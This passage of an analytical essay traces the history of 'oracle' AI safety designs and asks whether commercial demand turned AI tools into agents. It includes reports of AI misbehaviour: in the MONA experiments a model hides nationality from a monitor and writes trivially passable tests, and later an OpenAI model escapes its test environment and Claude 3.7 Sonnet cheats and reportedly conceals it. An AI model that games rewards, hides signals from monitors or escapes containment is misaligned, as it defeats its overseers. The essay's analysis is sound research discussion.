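Karnofsky left the most detailed account of losing confidence in tools. He had never been an oracle researcher, but his essay had started the 2012 debate, and by 2016 he was helping to direct the spending of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had been puzzled by how few computer scientists shared the Singularity Institute's worries. He had guessed that they had a good reason, probably the difference between tools and agents.

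The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes how he tested this guess. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He found that many of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular argument against them. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Some of them praised it, and he saw no critic use anything like his tool argument. He concluded that the distinction probably mattered less than he had thought.

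He also gave two technical reasons. First, in reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring, and he now thought this might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Second, deep learning produces systems whose workings are very hard to inspect. His tool depended on people being able to see why it recommended something, and he had assumed they usually could. He didn't give up on tools altogether, but he saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

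Karnofsky's point about reinforcement learning is closer to Branwen's learning argument than to the economic one, because it concerns what developers can build rather than what owners do with a tool once they have it. It does overlap with competitiveness, since a team that needs longer to build its system may lose to a faster one. But Karnofsky didn't mention customers who want their AI to act or rivals who remove the human check, and he seems to have reached his point by following the progress of machine learning.

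The change also led him from opposing support for work on AI risk to advocating it, and he described this shift as a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund the area. So the best-known supporter of tools gained influence over a good deal of money just as he was becoming less sure that anyone could make them work.

### The reply that newcomers heard

Sotala complained that the papers on confining AI discussed only whether the AI could escape. He named four, published between 2010 and 2016, including the FHI study, and said that none of them considered what would happen if the owner released the AI on purpose. A reader could easily conclude from these papers that preventing escape would be enough.

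Informal discussion had the same gap. According to Sotala, when a newcomer suggested boxing, the standard answer was that nobody can box an AI smarter than themselves. Someone would mention Yudkowsky's AI-box games, and people would then argue about how much the games proved. Sotala found this frustrating because he thought voluntary release was a much more convincing objection.

So if the usual answer put newcomers off, it did so with a claim about containment, and they were less likely to hear the economic argument. This is Sotala's recollection alone, but he had surveyed the literature and had no reason to play down the economic argument, which he was promoting himself.

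Another participant replied that everybody who had done useful work on oracles already knew about the problem. According to this participant, these researchers all thought it would be disastrous for several organisations to have oracles for long, and they were really asking whether a group that had the only oracle for about six months could use it to make the world safe. The participant added that they didn't say so openly because the public would hear it as a request to be trusted with running the world, but admitted that this claim was hard to check.

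The economic argument, if true, can't have surprised these researchers, because they had planned around it from the start. They would have had reason to stop only if they came to believe that no group would get such a lead, or that an oracle couldn't do enough in the time that lead allowed. None of them seems to have published either reason.

### Chess with an untrustworthy adviser

Armstrong came closest to giving a verdict in a 2020 proposal with Miller, Yampolskiy and others, *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. They called the approach "only moderately promising" and expected it to work only briefly at best. They still thought it deserved more study, because the stakes were enormous and aligning AI looked very difficult. They didn't explain why it would work only briefly. Possible reasons include competition and an oracle becoming too clever to contain.

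In the experiment, a chess player gets advice from a program that is much stronger than either player. A random draw decides whether the adviser wants the player to win or lose, and the player knows only the odds. A hostile adviser has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended obvious blunders. A friendly adviser can also struggle to earn the player's trust, because the best move may look strange and a hostile adviser could say anything a friendly one says to prove its good faith.

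The researchers wanted to find the lowest probability of friendliness at which players do better by taking the adviser's advice than by ignoring it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for future oracles than one of 20%. The researchers also proposed varying the length of the messages and letting the player ask questions.

A simpler game shows when an oracle can earn trust. One door hides a prize worth 10, another hides a prize worth 3, and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests a door before each choice. A friendly oracle points to the 10 first, which a hostile one would never do, so a player who finds the 10 can safely follow the second suggestion. This changes if another door takes 100 from the player, but only when opened second. A hostile oracle will then give away the 10 to gain the player's trust and point to the trap next. The friendly oracle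 no longer has any way to show that it is friendly, so a run of good answers proves little if one later answer could do much more harm than all of them did good.

Miller and colleagues hoped someone else would build the chess oracles. They acknowledged that the tests would not prepare anyone for an oracle that could manipulate its users into acting against their own interests, the kind Armstrong and O'Rorke had designed for.

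### Competitiveness as an entry requirement

By 2020, people who proposed safe designs had to say whether those designs could keep up with unsafe ones. Paul Christiano had done much to establish this requirement. One forum reader, trying to understand Christiano's approach, compared it to founding a company that makes safer cars, where the company would achieve little if hardly anybody bought them.

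Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, used the requirement to evaluate proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A method counted as competitive in training only if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing the whole lead. None of the eleven proposals is a counterfactual or low-bandwidth oracle. Hubinger didn't consider and reject either design, and he warned that the list was incomplete, so their absence shows only that they were no longer among the leading candidates.

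Two of the eleven proposals have much in common with an oracle. In one, *microscope AI*, people train a network to predict some body of data, use inspection tools to check that it isn't pursuing any objective, and then study what it has learned about the data. People use this knowledge but make all the decisions themselves. Hubinger called performance competitiveness perhaps the "biggest question mark" over this proposal, because it doesn't use agents.

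Hubinger's analysis is more precise than the general claim that agents win. He thought microscope AI might compete well if people mainly wanted AI for a few important choices, such as those of a chief executive, and badly if they wanted it for huge numbers of small ones. Suppose a person's time costs $50 for each decision. A company that makes ten strategic decisions a year would pay only $500 to keep a person in charge of them, while a delivery firm that makes a million routing decisions would pay $50 million. People might even pay extra to deal with a human decision-maker.

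The other proposal, *STEM AI*, is to train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns enough about people to deceive them. Hubinger expected it could bring vast economic benefits. But a system that must not think about humans can't help with aligning AI to human wishes, and its discoveries might make dangerous AI easier to build.

Hubinger therefore treated the lack of agency as a drawback to weigh, and included both proposals anyway. This counts against the idea that the economic argument had stopped researchers from considering question-answering systems.

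Question answering also appears in the list, but not under the name "oracle". Five of the eleven proposals use *amplification*, a method associated with Christiano. In its simplest version, a person answers questions with help from a model, developers train the model to imitate the pair's answers, and then the person uses the improved model to answer harder questions. Hubinger's prize-winning entry in Armstrong's 2019 contest was a scheme of this kind. Less than a year later, amplification had become one of the main approaches to alignment.

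Armstrong would also have recognized Hubinger's worry about the trained model. Hubinger wanted overseers to verify that the model chose each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the person would have said, rather than by the effects the answer would have.

### Armstrong's next problem

Armstrong had been a senior researcher at FHI. In February 2022, he and others launched a company called Aligned AI, according to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*. Later that year, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) introduced him as the company's "head boffin". He had begun studying how an AI should extend a concept it learned in one setting to another where its meaning is no longer obvious. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers can train a program on levels where the coin is always at the far right. The program may learn to run right instead of learning to fetch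 the coin, and the two behaviors look the same until the coin is placed somewhere else.

In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong said that this one problem was holding up safety research, and that solving it would be almost enough to align AI. In the discussion of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, he wrote that it "feels central to AI alignment, in the way that other approaches didn't". He said progress on it would be progress on alignment in general, so one mistake wouldn't make all the work useless. He also thought that several approaches he regarded as partial failures would become workable once it was solved.

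Armstrong didn't name oracles in these remarks, but the description fits them. An oracle design helps only with oracles, and a single flaw, such as one dangerous answer on the list, can make the whole design fail. His new problem had also come up in his work on oracles, where a system's idea of its box might change as it learned more. A way to make concepts carry over safely would solve that difficulty for both oracles and agents.

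Armstrong's co-founder, Rebecca Gorman, described a concern closer to economics. When they worked together, she would ask how anyone was going to get alignment research into real systems. Armstrong would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in, and she would ask about everybody else. They founded the company to answer that question. Concern about adoption therefore explains why Armstrong started a business, but not why he dropped oracles. If anything, his answers suggest he had expected the leading companies to accept safety measures willingly. His later posts with Gorman are about attempts to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, and language models that misbehave broadly after narrow training.

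FHI's own troubles overlap with the quiet period. *The misfit prodigy* reports that when the institute closed in 2024, after 19 years, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in its closing statement. The closure came too late to explain the drop in 2020, but according to the same statement, the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising starting that year. The freeze would have kept FHI from hiring a replacement for a researcher who changed subject. Armstrong did not give this as a reason for leaving, so it better explains why nobody at Oxford took over his work than why he stopped.

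The field's methods were also changing. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, describes an era, dominated by Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which researchers pictured AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. Armstrong and O'Rorke followed that tradition when they modelled an oracle as a perfect maximiser and asked what reward would make it harmless. By 2022 researchers could instead experiment on large language models, which didn't come with a reward function that anyone could write down.

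### The oracle as a language model

An idea that disappears from the literature may have been dropped, or it may have continued under another name or as part of another design. The low-bandwidth oracle comes closest to having been dropped, since later papers say little about choosing from a list of safe answers. The idea of a counterfactual oracle lasted longer.

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, whose lead author was Hubinger, starts from the idea that a large language model may be a predictor of the world that observes it through text. A user supplies some text, and the model predicts what would accompany it. For example, the user could supply the opening notes of a research project and ask for the report that a good team would have written a year later. Two of the paper's five authors, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, had also worked on oracles that may or may not ignore the effects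 of their answers.

They discussed the counterfactual oracle by name as a cure for self-fulfilling predictions. People would commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator gave a particular result, and then ask the model to predict a world in which it had done so. The difficulty is that an unlikely event calls for an explanation, and the model may find a sinister one. Suppose people ignore the output one time in a hundred, and the model thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a hidden hostile AI controls the generator and always produces that result. Once the model assumes that the result occurred, the probability of the hostile AI becomes

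$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

If people ignore the output only one time in a million, the same calculation gives about 99.9%. The model would then be predicting what a hostile AI's world looks like, and people would be reading the result. An oracle trained on real erasures would have evidence that they happen by chance, but a language model that only reads about an erasure would not.

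The people in the predicted world might also notice that something very unlikely had happened to them and suspect that they were in a simulation. Other predictors might be trying to anticipate this one, so its answer could matter even if nobody looked at it. Hubinger and his co-authors were "generally pessimistic" about the method for these reasons. They preferred to ask for predictions about worlds with no powerful AI, for example by asking only about the past. This is one of the clearest cases of researchers setting the counterfactual oracle aside for stated technical reasons.

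They also took competition seriously. A model that predicts an AI might reproduce a hostile one, so they wanted the model to predict only humans, which limits what it can do. They put the limit at roughly what a group of very capable people could achieve in about five years under perfect conditions. Below that limit, they thought a predictor could mostly keep up with an agent, because predicting people who make plans also produces plans.

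They saw one serious exception. A model that reasons in writing has to decide how to break a problem into steps, and the steps that suit a human may not suit the model. An agent could choose the steps it was best at. They accepted that the approach would fail above the ceiling, but hoped that people would by then have used it to align the next generation of systems, as in the old plan of using an oracle for a limited time.

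### Parts of the oracle inside agents

Other researchers put pieces of the oracle designs into agents. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* presents a counterfactual oracle as one example of a more general method, in which a machine plans its actions in an imaginary world that differs from the real one in a chosen way. In 2019, Tom Everitt and colleagues had already drawn a cause-and-effect diagram of the original oracle to show which outcomes it had a reason to influence.

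The most developed relative of the episodic reward comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to stop agents from learning plans in which an early step secretly prepares a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action partly for what it leads to. Their method rewards an action *a* taken in situation *s* only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be:

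$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big( r^{\text{immediate}}(s,a) + r^{\text{approval}}(s,a) \big)$$

The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

In one experiment, a language model first writes tests for a piece of code and then writes the code. Suppose easy tests earn a reward of 1 and lead to code that earns another 1, while thorough tests earn 1 and lead to code that earns only 0.6. Ordinary training adds these rewards together, so it favors easy tests, 2 to 1.6. Under MONA, the code's reward doesn't count toward the choice of tests. If the overseer adds 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.2 for easy ones, thorough tests score higher, 1.8 to 1.2. In the real experiment, ordinary training led the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward, but its code did better on a separate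 set of high-quality tests.

In another experiment, a model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve it. Nationality affected how the loans performed, so the model could score higher by using it. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to hide the nationality in the wording of the summary, where a monitor didn't notice it. The hidden signals returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. Approval has to come from a prediction of what an action will do, because an agent can learn to shape any outcome its reward depends on. Armstrong had hidden the oracle's graded answers from people for much the same reason.

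Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless arrived at the idea by another route. In their account of earlier work, they credit Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that act to win approval, but they don't discuss oracles. They cite Armstrong for a toy problem about a robot that blocks a camera.

They also acknowledged that the method would reduce performance. A MONA agent would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, because no overseer would have approved in advance a move that at first looked like a blunder even to top players. They advised developers not to use the method for the systems of 2025, whose failures people could still detect and fix, but wanted it ready for much stronger ones. A company under heavy commercial pressure thus published research on a safety method that it expected to reduce performance, so a competitive disadvantage can keep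 a method out of products without ending research on it.

The newest work on systems that only predict is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), part of Bengio's Scientist AI programme. It responds to the economic argument that any such system would be outcompeted because it can't search, run code or gather its own data. It argues that only the predictor has to be without goals, and that separate software around it can query databases and fetch documents by explicit rules that people can audit. The paper leaves the design of a full agent on this basis for later.

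The distinction between oracles and agents has also become harder to state. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes a language model that answers questions in a persistent world as an agent whose only actions are pieces of text. By that definition, Armstrong's oracles were also agents, with a narrower range of actions and less control over events. The paper accepts that superhuman AI may not strictly need to be an agent, but expects that pressure to reduce human oversight will make fully autonomous agents the most influential systems.

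## Has demand turned AI tools into agents?

According to the economic argument, people who own an AI that gives advice will connect it to something that acts, and will then stop checking its actions one by one because checking is slow. Tallinn made this prediction in 2011 and Branwen in 2016, when no AI was general enough to test it. By December 2026 the first part had clearly come true, and the second had partly come true, at least in software development, which has the best data.

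### From answering to acting

- June 2020: OpenAI gives outside programmers access to GPT-3. By Branwen's recollection, it took only a few weeks for somebody to connect the model to a command line and try to make it run by itself.
- June 2022: GitHub, the main site for sharing code, launches Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, call it the first widely adopted coding assistant built on a language model.
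- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which answers questions in a chat window.
- 2023: OpenAI adds plugins that let its models browse web pages, run code and use other companies' services. Hobbyists build programs such as AutoGPT that keep prompting a model to pursue a goal, with poor results.
- December 2024: Google releases Project Mariner, a research prototype that operates websites. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later explains that such agents can "get stuff done for you".
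- January 2025: Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, writes that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.
- First half of 2025: coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex become a product category. A developer describes a task, and the agent can write the complete set of changes.
- November 2026: Google DeepMind reveals that agents control part of its computing budget and choose which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, notes that the lab has not disclosed how large a part.

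Developers gave mostly commercial reasons, but a seller's enthusiasm is weaker evidence of demand than actual use. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for the traces that coding agents leave in public GitHub projects, and estimated that 22% to 29% of about 128,000 projects had adopted one by 21 February 2026. An earlier version put the figure at 16% to 23%, which it already described as very high for a technology only a few months old.

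One company's spending gives an idea of what buyers will pay. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for twice as many code changes per developer within a year. The firm's average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The firm set no limit on use, so it was probably willing to spend more than most buyers.

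Demand doesn't explain the timing, though. People tried to turn language models into agents in 2020 and again in 2023, but the results only became widely useful in 2025. The main change was that the models had become more capable. The evaluation group METR measures this by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long askilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

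Approving each step becomes much less attractive as a model's horizon grows. But the model still fails at half the tasks as long as its horizon, so a person or another system has to check the finished work.

### Who still checks the work?

Developers at the firm in the study submit their changes as *pull requests*, bundles of proposed code that a colleague traditionally reads before they join the main program. The number per developer doubled, roughly on schedule, and most of the checking moved to machines:

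| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. The more cautious estimate by He and colleagues is that using the tools raised a developer's output by about 46%.

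The firm's total volume of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Given the change in the share that people reviewed, they reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Much of the extra human reviewing consisted of approving changes without comment.

A manager would have a financial reason to let this happen. By April 2026 the firm was paying about $19 in Claude Code fees for each pull request. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, a fifteen-minute review costs $25, which is more than the agent's fees.

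The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss some defects and are a poor guide to whether the code will be hard to maintain. A company can also undo most code changes. Karnofsky valued the human check mainly for plans that nobody could undo, and we can't learn much about those from these results.

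The pattern across other organisations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. In a typical quarter, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by about eight percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors produce most of it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes, so they already worked with less review than most.

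### What would removing the person gain?

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools' effect shrank at each step from typing code to shipping a product. Developers who used all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone) wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many *commits*, or bundles of related edits, which is the paper's best-known result, a 180% increase. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

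The explanation offered is that people still do the later stages, and that machine output is a poor substitute for their effort. Economists measure this with an *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero when two inputs can't replace each other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

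Here *X* is the input from the earlier stage, *H* is the effort put into the later stage, and *Y* is the finished output. All three start at 1. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity.

| Earlier stage *X* | Later stage *H* | Output *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.80 |

Once the agents write 2.8 times as much code, making them infinitely productive would add almost nothing to the output. A machine that could also do the person's part would more than double it. So the gap between 180% and 30% limits what a company gains from better coding agents, but also gives it a strong reason to automate the work that comes after coding, as the firm that moved its reviews to AI did.

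However, between a commit and a release, people also decide which product is worth building and whether it is ready. A company that dropped every review would still have to wait for those decisions, so it would gain less than the last row of the table shows.

Customers may also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them. It isn't clear from the data which is true, but removing the human reviewer wouldn't help in either case.

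People also still do some things better than models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in METR's November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning has worked best on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Human help is therefore probably most valuable on questions whose answers are hardest to check, which are also the questions for which people would most have wanted an oracle.

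AI companies offer a different test, because they use much of what their agents produce and don't have to wait for customers. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

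Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling rules out the strongest claims some economists have made about bottlenecks, though a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. If this argument is right, the 30% rise in releases is a poor guide to what an AI company would gain by removing people.

Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was more cautious, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*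 (2026). The two statements give quite different impressions, but they don't strictly conflict, since AI can be a major factor in progress without making the whole process significantly faster.

The 88% figure is good evidence that people remain involved, but weaker evidence that they approve the AI's actions. Somebody who gives a system a goal, leaves it alone for two hours and then corrects its course has steered it, but the system still counts as an agent in this debate. The figure also implies that about one in eight changes did not need a person.

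Other evidence counts against the idea that agents simply replace tools. A huge number of people still use chat assistants, mostly without giving them control of anything important. Even by the higher estimate in *Agentic Much?*, more than 70% of GitHub projects had not adopted a coding agent by February 2026, although developers can use one without leaving a trace. But a chat assistant that searches the web and runs code before it replies does more than answer questions, so its popularity doesn't show that people prefer tools, and they may not notice whether they are using a tool or an agent.

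### How people scored the predictions

In late 2021, Branwen judged that the rebuttal to Karnofsky still basically stood. The main evidence was the US military's retreat from its promises about drones, and Branwen added that autonomous drones might already have killed people in Libya. This supports the claim about armed forces, but drones with narrow software are weak evidence about general AI, and Branwen was writing a year before ChatGPT's release.

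By 2023, eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, general AI systems existed, and a forum discussion returned to the debate. The person who opened it credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like generative AI so early, but thought Branwen seemed to be winning because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Someone replied that both sides were fairly wrong. This writer thought AI had become much more general than supporters of tools expected, yet was still "extremely non-agentic", which was surprising because so much ability had seemed to require agency.

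Another participant said they would admit to a serious mistake if the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete five years later, in 2028, and nobody had coordinated to slow them down. Such systems would be unable to take long series of actions without a human or to learn while in use. Models can often complete more than a day's skilled work, so the most important condition has already been settled in this person's favour.

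In a separate exchange in 2023, a sceptic and Branwen used "agency" in two different senses. The sceptic had almost accepted that tools become agents, but then found language models surprisingly lacking in agency, which no alignment theorist had predicted. Branwen answered that they showed an enormous amount, because people could put them in control of robots without further training. The sceptic granted that a model uses whatever tools it gets, but saw no drive to change the world to its liking. Both could be right. The economic argument requires only AI that people can send off to do things, whether or not the AI wants anything.

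Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the subject in 2025, once coding agents were on sale. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers an explanation that has held up well. It says companies are pursuing agents because "it makes business sense": users want them and investors are excited.

They also make the stronger claim that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its developers want this. Their examples include an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on coding tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid it. These cases are about the effects of training, so they would be worrying even if no customer had ever asked for an agent, and they aren't evidence that demand turned tools into agents.

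As of the end of 2026, Karnofsky seems to have been right that tools would come first, but wrong that they would remain the default. The first widely used general systems answered questions and left the action to people, which few of his critics had expected, but their makers later turned them into agents. Yudkowsky's 2012 remark that human advice often adds too little to be worth getting describes the software firm's reviews fairly well. Branwen's 2016 essay was right that tools would become agents, but it gave no date, so its timing can't be judged.

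### Does a correct prediction mean the research was a waste?

Someone deciding in 2019 whether to study oracles or agents would have benefited from believing the prediction that demand would turn tools into agents. Agents now do much of the work at the leading AI companies, and nobody would have paid $856 a month for a system that picks from a list of 32 answers. Research on controlling agents applies directly to the products that companies sell, while an oracle design applies only if someone chooses to restrict a system, which few companies have had a reason to do so far.

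But the prediction was about where AI would end up, and general AI first spent some time as a question-answerer. About two and a half years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the spread of coding agents. Karnofsky once thought that a week with a powerful planner could be enough to solve AI safety. The systems of 2023 were far weaker than the planner he had in mind, so people did not miss a chance to have an oracle do this. But they spent those years relying on answers from systems whose makers had no dependable way to make them honest. If this period was always going to be short, that was a reason to do the research early.

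The rise of agents has also created a new use for something like an oracle. At the firm that doubled its output, an AI reviewer examines 84% of pull requests and reports what it finds in changes that another AI usually wrote. If the firm trained this reviewer on how satisfied developers were with its reports, the reviewer could do well by being agreeable. Armstrong and O'Rorke were trying to solve this problem when they rewarded an oracle only for answers that nobody read.

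Their remedy fits this case fairly well. The firm could pick one change in a hundred at random, hide the AI reviewer's verdict, have an expert examine the code thoroughly, and train the reviewer only on those cases. A team of 100 developers working at the April 2026 rate would need about 44 such examinations a month. That might be affordable, but an expert can miss a well-hidden fault, and a reviewer trained this way could still end up with a goal other than a good grade. Bengio's proposal to have a predictor guard agents has the same difficulties on a larger scale.

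So the prediction's success gave researchers good reason to stop treating oracles as a permanent alternative to agents, but little reason to stop studying how to get trustworthy answers from a capable system. The loss from stopping that research is harder to judge. The formal designs still had unsolved technical problems in 2019, only a handful of people were working on them, and a few more years of work might have produced nothing a company could use. The loss would be large only if someone would otherwise have solved those problems in time to check the first agents.
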